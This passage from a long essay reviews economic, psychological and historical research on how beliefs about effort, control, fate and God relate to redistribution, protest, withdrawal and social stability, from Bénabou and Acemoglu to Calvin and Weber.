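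The result in this example depends on when equal sharing begins and how averse people are to risk. If sharing began at once, the middle group would gain $5,872 immediately, more than it expects to lose later, so it would vote in favour. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average outcome. The middle group also switches to voting in favour once its coefficient exceeds 0.35, and most of the estimates that Bénabou and Ok cite lie between 0.5 and 2. In a second version of the example, with better odds for middle-class children, that threshold rises to 1.

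Bénabou and Ok then applied the idea to American data on how families moved between tenths of the income distribution in 1969–1976 and 1979–1986. About 64% of people had below-average incomes, but they estimated that roughly half could expect an above-average income some twenty years later, so this kind of hope can be realistic. But even mild risk aversion outweighed it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5, 81% of people would prefer redistribution over that period in one of their estimates. They concluded that the wish for insurance probably mattered more to American voters than the prospect of getting rich.

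Voters in this model have beliefs about their odds of moving up or down, but not about their power to change those odds. Families rise or fall as if by lottery, regardless of effort. The model also explains only how people vote on taxes, and someone who loses such a vote may still be very unlikely to riot.

### Beliefs about whether effort pays

Other economists have focused on the belief that working hard improves one's prospects, which is close to a belief in personal control. In their theories, this belief can lead to more than one kind of stable society. A society is stable in this sense if its beliefs and policies keep reproducing each other, even if people riot.

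In a 1995 model by the French economist Thomas Piketty, everyone wants the same kind of society but people disagree about how much effort matters. They can find out only by working hard themselves, which is a burden. A family that works hard and has bad luck may reasonably conclude that effort achieves little. It then works less, so it never gets the evidence that might have changed its mind. Another family works hard, does well and keeps working. It opposes high taxes because it thinks they would discourage useful effort, while the first family sees little harm in them. The two families can disagree for generations without either reasoning badly. Two countries with identical economies can therefore end up with different taxes because earlier generations had different experiences.

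Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos added a concern for fairness in 2005. They assumed that people accept inequality that comes from effort but want to correct inequality that comes from luck or connections. Suppose, for illustration, that luck creates 10 units of inequality in each of two countries. In the first, voters believe that effort matters and keep taxes low. People who can earn a lot therefore work very hard, which adds 30 units, so luck accounts for only a quarter of the total. In the second, voters believe that luck matters and set high taxes. Working hard pays less, so effort adds only 10 units and luck accounts for half. The result in each country confirms what its voters already believed.

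Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave a more psychological explanation in 2006. People often fail to work as hard as they mean to, so believing that effort pays can help them, even if they have to forget evidence to the contrary. Parents may teach their children the same belief. It is more useful where the welfare state is small, because people who stop trying there will suffer for it. So people who expect low taxes have a reason to believe in effort, and that belief leads them to vote for low taxes. Those who expect generous benefits have less need of the belief, so they can be more realistic about effort, and they vote for generous benefits.

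Bénabou and Tirole cite survey figures consistent with this. About 30% of Americans said that luck rather than effort or education determines income, compared with 54% of Europeans. About 29% of Americans thought the poor were trapped in poverty, compared with 60% of Europeans.

The figures fit other explanations too. In slides for a talk in Stockholm, Bénabou presents a model in which the greater political influence of the wealthy can lead to more than one lasting combination of inequality and policy, without assuming that beliefs about effort differ. In that model, a welfare state can unravel if new technology raises inequality.

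If these models are roughly right, a society can be orderly without a belief in effort. The country of doubters lasts as long as the country of believers because its voters have chosen taxes and public spending that protect them from the bad luck they expect, as voters in Denmark and France have for decades. But the doubters still need some confidence that they can act together through government. Someone who doubted both his own efforts and politics would not fit into either country.

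Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso tested part of this reasoning in a 2018 study. They surveyed thousands of people in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden, and asked how many of every 100 children from the poorest fifth of families would reach each fifth of the income distribution as adults. Americans thought about 12 would reach the top fifth, when the true figure was about 8. Europeans tended to overestimate how many poor children would stay poor.

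The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group material suggesting that poor children rarely get ahead. It made left-wing and right-wing respondents about equally pessimistic. Those on the left became more supportive of redistribution, especially policies meant to equalise opportunity, such as spending on education. Those on the right hardly changed their views on policy, apparently because they didn't trust the government to help. Because the group was chosen at random, this is better evidence than a comparison of countries. It suggests that people who lose faith in individual effort will turn to politics only if they already have some faith in it. However, the researchers measured answers to a questionnaire soon after a brief message, and someone who has spent twenty years in a declining mill town may react quite differently.

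### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

Hope and belief in effort might explain why people leave the rich alone. Another possibility is that the rich have to make concessions to keep the peace. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the ruling classes of several European countries gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century mainly to prevent revolution, even though these new voters could be expected to tax them.

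An elite that fears revolt could offer higher wages or poor relief, but it could stop paying once the danger had passed. In an invented example, a worker gets 10 in a normal year, 15 in a year when the elite pays extra to prevent a revolt, and 13 in every year after a revolution, which destroys some of the country's wealth. Workers can revolt only in unusual years, such as when the army is away or a slump has brought crowds onto the streets.

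If such a year comes once in ten, a worker who accepts the offer gets 15 now and can then expect an average of 10.5 a year. Unless he is very short-sighted, he will do better to revolt and get 13 every year, however sincerely the rich promise to keep paying. The elite can stop him only by giving workers the vote, because workers are the majority and can then set taxes that bring them 15 every year. Economists call the elite's inability to guarantee future payments a commitment problem. In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the same problem to explain why harmful institutions persist.

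Now suppose that workers can revolt in eight years out of ten. The elite will have to pay them in most years, so a worker who stays quiet can expect an average of 14. He prefers this to revolution, and the elite keep their monopoly of power. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and an early welfare state. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled much of the rural vote and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

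In Britain, riots came before reform several times. The Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830 preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the act of 1867. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament in 1831 that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After the 1832 act, only 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million still could not. The 1867 act raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working men a majority in every urban constituency. Inequality in England and Wales, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all), rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and then fell to 0.44 by 1901.

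Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Governments there may have feared similar revolutions, though the revolutionaries' ideas may also have persuaded some reformers.

None of this proves what the reformers were thinking. Grey had reason to exaggerate the danger because he wanted a reluctant parliament to pass his bill. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry between parties and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed to extending the vote, especially to women.

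In their account, workers get concessions because they can actually take the factories and the land. An elite that knew workers only felt powerful would give them nothing. If workers lost their bargaining power, to AI or anything else, the elite would have less reason to share, even if workers still felt influential.

Belief matters in one place, the workers' decision whether to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson mention this in a footnote but set it aside and treat the poor as a single person. In reality, as in Granovetter's model of riots, each worker's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. To revolt, workers therefore need confidence in one another as well as strength.

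### Does having a say make people happier?

Some researchers have studied whether having more control makes people more satisfied with their lives. Switzerland is a good place to study this because its 26 cantons give citizens different powers to propose laws and call referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) used a 1992 survey in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10, with an average of 8.2. They scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6, based partly on how many signatures a citizen needs to force a vote.

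People in the more democratic cantons were more satisfied, after adjustment for age, income, employment, education and other factors. Frey and Stutzer suggested that voters who can overrule politicians may get policies they like better, and that people may also enjoy taking part whatever the result. The second explanation resembles the finding by Lind and his colleagues that students valued a chance to speak even when it was too late to change the decision.

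But French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy than German-speaking ones, and their residents may differ in how satisfied they are or in how they answer such questions. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2008) repeated the analysis with data from 2000, in which respondents rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and accounted for language and religion. Once they accounted for language, they found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction, and no effect within language groups either.

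Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also found very little evidence of a robust link between referendums and happiness. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the apparent effect disappears once researchers account for people's satisfaction with democracy. She thought referendums were more likely to affect people's views of their political system than their feelings about their private lives, in which politics usually plays a small part. The original claim has not held up well, and the Swiss studies could not show what happens to people who have no say at all, because even cantons with few referendums are democracies.

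*Beyond God and Government* used data on 490,579 people in many countries to compare three possible sources of well-being: religious belief, trust in government and personal control. People who reported more personal control also reported better health, more happiness and greater life satisfaction, even after the analysis allowed for the other two. This was true in rich and poor countries and in equal and unequal ones. In wealthy countries, people with more personal control also seemed to suffer less from income inequality. Religious belief was associated with better health in wealthy economies but worse health in poor ones.

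A sample of nearly half a million makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what causes what. Illness and poverty reduce people's control over their lives, so healthy people may feel in control because they are healthy. Cheerful people may also answer every question more positively.

Well-being and stability can move together, but they are not the same thing. In Tunisia, Gallup reported that the share of people it classed as "thriving" fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010, just before the revolution, even though the economy was growing. But many unhappy countries have had no revolution, and people whose lives are improving can still cause unrest. Hirschman recalled Tocqueville's observation that people who are getting richer may remain disaffected for a long time, because money doesn't immediately get them accepted by the old elite. A merchant who has grown rich but still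 can't hold office may be happier than his labourers and more dangerous to the government.

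## Does feeling powerless make people rebel, withdraw or turn to authority?

Suppose a warehouse manager starts telling packers their shifts only a day in advance and refuses to discuss it. A packer who can no longer plan her week might join a strike or slash the manager's tyres. She might instead stop going to union meetings and eventually stop voting. Or she might decide that management knows best, pray more, or want a stronger government. Psychologists have a theory for each of these responses, but the quality of the evidence varies a great deal.

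How people most often respond to feeling powerless helps determine whether stability depends on belief in human control. If they turn to authority, losing that belief could make a government more secure, at least for a while. If they withdraw, any damage will be slow. Losing the belief would quickly lead to disorder only if people rebelled.

The theories also concern different beliefs. Research on turning to authority and on withdrawal is mostly about personal control, while research on protest is mostly about group efficacy, another name for Bandura's collective efficacy. The packer could feel she has no control over her own week and still be sure that a strike would work.

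### Finding order somewhere else

According to compensatory control theory, people need to believe that events are not random. They usually meet this need by believing that they control their own lives. When that belief weakens, they become anxious and look for another source of order. This could be a God who directs events, a competent government or perhaps even an AI system, because each means that something is in charge. Once the world seems orderly again, the anxiety fades and people feel confident enough to make plans. On this theory, when a packer starts to pray more, her faith helps her get on with her life, so she has not given up.

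Aaron Kay and colleagues tested the theory in *God and the Government* (2008), which reports five studies. In the best-known one, participants wrote briefly about something good that had happened to them in the past few months. Half had to choose an event they had fully controlled, and the rest one they hadn't controlled at all. The event had to be good so that a bad mood wouldn't explain any effect. Participants then rated how plausible it was that God or some other nonhuman entity at least partly controlled events and that the world was unfolding according to its plan.

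People who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more in a God who controls events. The memory made no difference for participants who were asked about God as a creator instead. This fits the theory, because a God who made the world and then left it alone would not be much help to someone who wants events to be under control.

In another experiment, people defended their social and political system more strongly after the researchers lowered their sense of control. Conversely, when the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside sources of control, participants had a stronger illusion of personal control.

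The remaining study used survey data from 67 nations and concerned government rather than God. People who felt less control over their lives were more in favour of government control. That is consistent with the theory, but a simpler explanation is that poor or sick people tend to have less control over their lives and more need of public help, so they may want the government to do more for practical reasons.

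Kristin Laurin, Kay and David Moscovitch, in *On the belief in God*, asked 47 people to imagine something that made them anxious. Anxiety strengthened belief in a controlling God only among those whose sense of control the exercise also lowered. Neither anxiety nor a lack of control may be enough on its own to strengthen that belief.

If God and government meet the same need, people who lose faith in one should rely more on the other. In 2010 Kay and four colleagues reported a test of this idea in which they surveyed Malaysian university students two weeks before the country's 2008 general election and again two weeks after it, as Scientific American's *In God We Trust* recounts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), the students saw the government as less stable before the vote than after it, and also believed more strongly in a controlling God before the vote. In a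 separate experiment, people led to think that science made divine intervention unlikely supported the government more than people led to think that God might intervene.

Comparing two dates cannot rule out other causes. Some students may have prayed before the election for the same reason they pray before an exam. It is also slightly odd that the government seemed more stable afterwards, since the ruling coalition had just lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since 1969.

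People may also find order in an idea, such as the belief that hard work brings success. In *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, Goode, Keefer and Molina (2014) asked 64 Americans to describe an incident over which they'd had complete control or none, then measured how strongly they held that belief. On a seven-point scale, those who recalled having no control averaged 4.1 and the others 3.6. A second experiment, with 89 people, produced the same effect and included a group whose sense of control the researchers didn't try to change. In a third, people who had recalled having no control felt less anxious about the future after reading an essay on meritocracy.

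This result fits poorly with Piketty's model, in which families learn from bad luck that effort achieves little. Here, a reminder of helplessness made people believe in effort more. Both could be right if people hold on to the belief at first and abandon it after years of disappointment, but these experiments measured only what people said soon after the reminder. Goode and colleagues also warn that the effect may be limited to the United States.

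### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

The original finding about God came from groups of about nine people each. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that a study this small would detect an effect of realistic size only 12% to 17% of the time. A clear result from such a study usually exaggerates the effect, because only a big difference can stand out among so few people.

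Seven earlier attempts to repeat the finding had all been part of studies with other aims. Most gave only weak evidence, and the one very strong result came from a conference poster. So Hoogeveen and colleagues ran the experiment again with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Kay was a co-author. The team fixed its hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting data, so that nobody could search the results for a favourable comparison.

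The memory task did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. On the seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.55, slightly below the 2.76 of those who recalled a controllable one. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20 respectively, a difference too small to support the theory.

Hoogeveen and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The Dutch data were 5.4 times more probable if the task had no effect than if it increased belief, and the American data were 11.2 times more probable. Someone who had given the effect a 50% chance of being real would now give it about a 16% chance in the Netherlands and 8% in the United States.

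The task also left the two groups feeling about equally in control of their lives, so it did not create the difference needed to test the theory. Participants had followed the instructions, and Americans rated their control over the event at 5.9 out of 7 in one group and 2.3 in the other. One American in the "no control" group described a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner, which is unlikely to make anyone doubt that they control their own life.

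The replication is therefore strong evidence against the experiment but weaker evidence against the theory, which is about people who really feel they have lost control. Kay's team had found in a separate pilot study that the task lowered people's sense of control. Goode's participants also reported less control after a similar task, 4.7 against 5.3, but their instructions didn't specify a pleasant event, so some may have remembered accidents or job losses. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried various ways of lowering people's sense of control in seven experiments and found no evidence that they worked. Laboratory attempts to weaken people's belief in free will have had similar problems.

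Hoogeveen and colleagues did not test whether people who lose control become more supportive of their government, and that support matters more for political order than religious belief does. They also left out the original comparison with a creator God so that they needed fewer participants. A short writing task on a computer cannot reproduce the experience of a war or a serious illness, when people might be most likely to turn to a church or a strong leader.

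The wider research still shows an effect, but the evidence looks weaker than it did. In 2015 Mark Landau, Kay and Jennifer Whitson pooled 55 studies in which researchers threatened people's sense of control and measured how much they then looked for order or structure of any kind. The average correlation was 0.24. Van Elk and Lodder later found a probable coding error that had hidden signs that studies with disappointing results were missing. Their own estimate was 0.26, which fell to 0.186 when they corrected for the missing studies. That accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation between people.

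One pattern in the replication did fit the theory. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more in a controlling God, although the correlation was small. Dutch participants showed no such correlation. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people in a secular country with a generous welfare state may rely on government or science instead, but they didn't test this. The American correlation could also run the other way, since believing that God decides what happens may make people feel less in control.

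### Do people at the bottom defend the system?

According to system justification theory, a related idea, people want to see the social arrangements they live under as fair. In a more surprising version of the theory, the people who do worst under those arrangements sometimes defend them most. Depending on someone whose power seems undeserved is unpleasant, so a worker who can't leave her job may find it easier to believe her boss deserves the power.

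van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015), in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, reported five studies that support this. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially thought their supervisor's authority more legitimate. One might have expected the opposite, because workers who dislike the boss and can afford to leave have often left already. In a second study, people who generally felt powerless thought the economic system more legitimate. The researchers then induced feelings of powerlessness in experiments, and participants became readier to justify the social system and the government's authority. This happened even when they had read explanations of race, class and gender inequality that blamed the system.

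Some of this may reflect how people answer questionnaires. *A sense of power and system justification* (Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the idea in Japan and found that people who felt powerless justified the system more, but so did people who felt powerful. Both results could appear if some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

The largest test used people's real social position instead of their feelings. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, analysed two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. The theory's more surprising version predicts that members of low-status groups will generally see their system as more legitimate than members of high-status groups do. On average, they saw it as less legitimate or practically the same. Brandt found little or no sign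 that the predicted pattern depended on a country's inequality or civil liberties.

People with low status don't always feel powerless. A poor docker in a strong union may feel quite powerful, so Brandt's result doesn't directly contradict van der Toorn and colleagues. But people with low status have less power on average, and if powerlessness strongly increased their loyalty, some trace of it should have appeared in a sample this large. The OECD survey of 30 countries is even harder to reconcile with a strong effect, because people who felt they had no say were far less likely to trust their government. Powerlessness may make people slightly more likely to defend the system, but in most countries their grievances seem to have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

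### Why people stop trying

The best-known theory of withdrawal began with a chance observation. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that in the 1960s two students at the University of Pennsylvania worked with dogs that had received electric shocks they could not avoid. When the students later put these dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier, most of them never learned to do it, while other dogs learned very easily.

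Steven Maier and Martin Seligman designed an experiment to find out why. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. The researchers paired each of these dogs with another that got the same shocks at the same moments but could not stop them. A third group got no shocks. Only the dogs without control later failed to escape. Dogs that had learned to end a shock before they experienced uncontrollable ones were protected from this effect.

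By Maier and Seligman's definition, an animal has control if its chance of relief depends on what it does. If a dog gets relief 80% of the time when it presses the panel and 20% of the time when it doesn't, it has a good deal of control. If the chance is 20% either way, it has none. Maier and Seligman thought the dogs learned that nothing they did mattered, expected this to remain true and so stopped trying. They called this learned helplessness. Other researchers then gave people loud noises they couldn't stop or anagrams with no solution, to see whether they too would give up on later tasks. Maier and Seligman reviewed the evidence in *Learned Helplessness* (1976) and argued that uncontrollable events affected motivation, thinking and emotion.

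Forty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that the original theory "got it backwards". Passivity is animals' default response to prolonged suffering, so they do not learn it. They can, however, learn that they have control.

The revision came from research on the brain, mostly in male rats. Long exposure to shocks activates cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and this makes the rat passive and fearful. If the rat finds that turning a wheel ends the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and calms the brainstem. When researchers activated the brainstem cells with drugs, rats that had never been shocked behaved as if helpless. The original theory also did not easily explain why the passivity wore off within two or three days, while the protection from learning control lasts much longer.

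Control did not protect the rats from every effect of the shocks. Baratta and colleagues point out that the rats' stress hormones rose by the same amount whether or not the animals could stop the shocks. This seems to conflict with the human experiments in Bandura's review, in which people who thought they had control showed less bodily stress.

If something similar is true of people, which is a large assumption, long hardship could make them passive even if nobody had persuaded them that they were powerless, while merely telling comfortable people that they had no control might not. A tenant who had once forced her landlord to repair the roof might cope better with later setbacks than a neighbour who had never won anything. People also stop going to meetings for reasons unrelated to brain chemistry, such as preferring to spend the evening at home.

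In 1999 the political scientist Joe Soss compared Americans on two kinds of benefit. Mothers on means-tested welfare dealt with caseworkers who had wide discretion over them, and many concluded that complaining was useless or risky. They tended to assume that the rest of government worked the same way, and they were less likely to vote. People on disability insurance, who usually got a response when they contacted their programme, were less inclined to draw these conclusions. The two groups also differed in age, income and other ways that Soss could only partly take into account. Still, his findings suggest that people can learn from dealing with one office whether it is worth speaking up to any part of government.

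### Protest needs hope, but violence may not

People who feel powerless are generally less likely to protest. In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) pooled 182 results on what moves people to act together. People were more likely to act if they thought their group was suffering an injustice, identified with the group, or believed it could succeed. Each factor had a medium-sized effect even when the researchers controlled for the other two, and experiments indicated that the effects were causal. These results support Bandura's view that protesters are hopeful people.

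Van Zomeren and colleagues found that belief in success predicted action better when people faced a specific grievance, such as a planned power station nearby, than when they faced a lasting disadvantage, such as ethnic discrimination. Identification with the group predicted action in both cases. Someone who faces ethnic discrimination may march out of loyalty or pride without expecting the march to achieve anything.

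Most of this research was about petitions, demonstrations and other fairly moderate protest. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) asked whether the same beliefs lead people to violence. They surveyed 332 people about student protests against tuition fees in Germany, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages, and 466 British Muslims about their country's foreign policy. Overall, people who thought their group was powerless were less inclined to support protest within the rules and more inclined to support action that broke them.

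The emotions also differed. Anger was associated mainly with peaceful protest, and contempt with the more extreme kind. Tausch and colleagues suggest that angry people still want the other side to change its behaviour, so they have a reason to keep talking to it, while contemptuous people have given up on it.

Powerless groups may also have little to lose. In 2006, the psychologist Daan Scheepers and colleagues published experiments in which groups stuck with low status disparaged a rival group more provocatively, which they called a "nothing to lose" strategy. Tausch and colleagues don't regard breaking the rules as irrational, because a group that cannot win a vote may hope that violence will provoke the government into overreacting and win sympathy abroad. They cite a 1968 study, in the context of the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, in which people who felt powerless were more willing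 to use violence.

An experiment from 1990 suggests that a little hope may be enough to prevent this. Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam told students that they had failed to qualify for a privileged group and let them choose how to respond. Students tended to choose rule-breaking collective action only when the group was completely closed to people like them. When it admitted even 2% of them, most preferred to accept the outcome or try again as individuals. This resembles Hirschman's tunnel, in which drivers stay in their lane as long as they think it may move. But the students lost very little by being rejected, and people who have lost their homes may want better odds than 2%.

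The surveys by Tausch and colleagues have a different weakness, because they measured each person's beliefs and intentions at the same time. People who already favour violence have a good reason to say that peaceful protest is useless. Also, most people who say they would support an attack never carry one out.

Even so, a loss of hope could reduce protest and increase violence at the same time. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which 20% would join a march and 1% would attack a police station. If people lost hope of being heard, those shares might change to 10% and 2%, which would mean 1,000 fewer marchers and 100 more attackers. A mayor who looked only at the size of demonstrations would miss the increase in violence.

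### When each response is likely

No study described here let the same people choose between protest, violence, withdrawal and deference to authority, so any account of when each occurs is partly guesswork. The conditions for peaceful protest are the best established. People protest when they are angry about an injustice, feel they belong to the group that suffers it and think the group can win. A packer, for example, is more likely to strike if her union won its last dispute.

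Violence probably becomes more likely when people share a grievance but think no permitted way of addressing it will work, especially if they despise the authorities. The surveys support this for attitudes toward violence. It is an inference that the same conditions lead to actual violence, which also depends on weapons, leaders and the police.

Withdrawal seems most likely when hardship lasts a long time and people have few memories of changing anything. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments on rats and studies like Soss's. We can also reasonably infer that isolation makes withdrawal more likely, because a packer who works alone on the night shift has nobody to strike with and no way to find out that others are angry too.

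People probably turn to an authority only if it looks able to restore order and they do not blame it for their loss of control. The packer has little reason to seek comfort from the manager who took away her choice of shifts. If a flood had closed the warehouse instead, she might well look to the government. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks after them. Patriotism and fear could explain that rise even if people were not compensating for lost control, and the theory's experiments are too unreliable to show whether they were.

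People may also move from one response to another. In 1975 the psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed that people who expect to have control react to losing it with anger and extra effort, and become helpless only after repeated failure. Those who never expected control may give up straight away. Nobody has shown that this applies to whole societies. If it does, people who had always assumed that humans were in charge would probably fight the loss of control before they got used to it.

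## How did societies keep order when people believed God or fate was in control?

Pharaohs ruled Egypt for nearly three thousand years, with some long interruptions, and emperors ruled China for more than two thousand. Few people in either place would have said that humans controlled what happened to their society. Egyptians believed that their king maintained an order the gods had made, and Chinese officials taught that Heaven chose the ruling dynasty. Most Europeans in 1400 thought something similar about God and their kings. All of these societies lasted for many generations, so a society can be stable without believing that humans are in control.

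The strongest historical objection to the claim that belief in human control holds societies together is that many societies kept order while believing God or fate was in control, though the evidence has gaps. Priests and officials wrote most of the surviving texts, so historians know much less about what peasants thought. Villagers who dug canals together presumably believed they could achieve something as a group, at least locally. These societies were also violent. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that murder was more than ten times as common in late medieval Europe as it is there today. Even so, it is hard to name a society before the eighteenth century in which most people thought humans controlled its course.

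### Few of them thought effort was useless

A strict fatalist believes that God, fate or some impersonal force fixes outcomes whatever people do. Someone can believe that God has decided everything without being a strict fatalist. If God has decided that a family will eat next winter because the father ploughs in spring, the father still has to plough.

The Stoics, a philosophical school founded in Athens around 300 BCE, held that an unbroken chain of causes determines everything. Their opponents replied with what Cicero, in *On Fate*, calls the lazy argument. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he sends for a doctor. If he is fated to die, no doctor can save him, so there is no point in sending for one in either case. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, answered that the means are fated along with the end. The man may be fated to recover *by* sending for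 the doctor, just as an athlete fated to wrestle at Olympia must also be fated to have an opponent.

Chrysippus also wanted to keep praise and blame. A push starts a cylinder rolling, he said, but it rolls because of its shape. Likewise, one man hits back at an insult and another shrugs because their characters differ, so each is responsible for what he does. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic, spent much of his reign fighting on the Danube, which suggests he didn't think effort was pointless.

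Augustine, a North African bishop, argued in *The City of God* in the early fifth century that God foreknows what people will do without taking away their wills, because those wills are among the causes he foreknows. But in his later writings he insisted that since Adam's fall nobody can choose the good without God's grace. He also thought that God gives kingdoms to good and bad rulers alike, for reasons people often cannot see.

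John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer of Geneva, taught in his *Institutes* that God had chosen some people for salvation and others for damnation, and that nothing they did could change the choice. But he criticized Christians who used providence as an excuse for carelessness. He wrote that God has set the length of each life and has also given people foresight and remedies to protect it, so they should use them. He also rejected the excuse that a murderer had only carried out God's plan.

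Muslim theologians disagreed about the same problem. The Mu'tazilites thought people must create their own acts, since God would otherwise be unjust to punish them. Al-Ash'ari (died c. 935), whose school became one of the most influential in Sunni Islam, replied that God creates every act and the human being "acquires" it. He contrasted a man who shivers with a man who walks across a room. God creates both movements, but only the second man has acquired his, so only he is responsible for it. *Islam et fatalisme* describes this as a modified determinism, midway between the view that God compels people and the view that he has handed them the power to act. Many Muslims found al-Ash'ari's idea baffling, and "subtler than al-Ash'ari's acquisition" became a proverb for anything obscure.

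Karma is even further from strict fatalism. In most Hindu and Buddhist teaching, people's past deeds, including those of earlier lives, shape their present fortunes, and what they do now will shape their future, including their next birth. Some ancient Indians rejected this. Makkhali Gosala, a contemporary of the Buddha and a leader of the Ajivika sect, reportedly taught that effort achieves nothing and that each soul passes through a fixed course of lives, like a ball of thread that unrolls to its end. The Ajivikas survived in India for well over a thousand years, but they lived among people who did not share their views. There seems to be no record of a large state where most people did.

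After the Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty in about 1046 BCE, they explained that Heaven had withdrawn its support from the Shang because of their misrule. Under this doctrine, known as the Mandate of Heaven, a king could lose Heaven's favour by behaving badly. In the fourth century BCE, the philosopher Mencius quoted an old saying that Heaven sees as the people see. He also said that whoever killed the last Shang king had punished a criminal, not murdered a sovereign.

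These traditions mostly denied that humans had the final say over events but still held people responsible for their conduct. They therefore conflict much more with belief in human control than with belief in personal control.

### What believers in fate tell pollsters

Ordinary believers may not follow such distinctions, and outsiders have often assumed that they don't. The political scientist Samuel Huntington treated fatalism as inherent to Islam in his theory of a "clash of civilizations". The sociologist Acevedo tested this by comparing Muslims and Christians in survey data from mostly Muslim countries. If Islam itself made people fatalistic, the Christians should have been less so. But Acevedo concluded that religious denomination alone doesn't explain fatalism, and in Indonesia the Christians were more fatalistic than the Muslims. Muslims did believe more strongly that cosmic forces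 control how life turns out. Acevedo thinks history, politics and economic conditions explain much of the fatalism that observers have blamed on doctrine.

Americans are not a very good contrast to Muslims either. In a Gallup survey, 33% of Americans chose "totally agree" in response to a statement about life being predetermined. The figure was higher in Jordan (54%), Pakistan (50%) and Indonesia (45%), but lower in Iran (30%) and Kuwait (14%).

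What people say about fate may reveal little about what they will do, as Egypt shows. Rashwan (2014), in *Fatalism in Post-Revolution Egypt*, reports that in the 2005–2010 wave of the World Values Survey, 54% of Egyptians chose the most fatalistic answer to a question about fate. Yet they averaged 6.0 out of 10 on a question about free choice and control. Within a few years, millions of Egyptians joined the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak.

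In the summer of 2012, just after a presidential election, Rashwan surveyed 136 Egyptian adults at universities, workplaces and demonstrations. He asked whether they agreed with two statements, that "I decide my future" and that God had decided it and it was outside their control, and placed them side by side so that people would notice the contradiction. People's answers to one were unrelated to their answers to the other. In *Fatalism and revolution*, Rashwan and Jenkins found that people who thought fate controlled their lives were less willing to protest, while belief that God controlled events made no difference. More devout Muslims were also less likely to believe in blind fate.

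This was a small convenience sample, and about 70% of participants had attended or were attending university, so it can't represent Egyptians as a whole. The results do suggest that polls asking about "God or fate" combine two beliefs with different effects. A demonstrator may well believe that God has decided the outcome and also wants her to protest.

Some believers do play down their own powers. Littlewood and Dein (2013), in *‘Islamic fatalism’*, interviewed 44 Bangladeshi psychiatric patients and relatives in east London, who often appealed to God and put little emphasis on personal agency. They argue that this made sense given the families' origins in rural Sylhet. A farmer on a flood plain has little control over his harvest, so he is fairly accurate when he says it is in God's hands.

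### Why people who could not change their fate worked so hard

Calvin's followers believed that nothing they did could save them, so they had more reason than most to give up. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–1905), Max Weber argued that they worked hard instead. He accepted that fatalism was the logical conclusion of predestination, but he thought hardly anyone could bear not knowing whether they were damned. Calvin's church, he argued, offered no relief, because neither a priest nor a sacrament could alter God's choice.

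Pastors therefore told anxious believers that they had a duty to consider themselves chosen, and that steady work was the best cure for doubt. Work could not earn salvation, but a disciplined life came to seem a sign of it. A merchant who wanted to see that sign in himself had to stay disciplined every day, since he could not make up for a bad week by going to confession. He also disapproved of luxury, so he put his profits back into the business. Weber thought this attitude had helped modern capitalism develop, though he did not claim it was the only cause.

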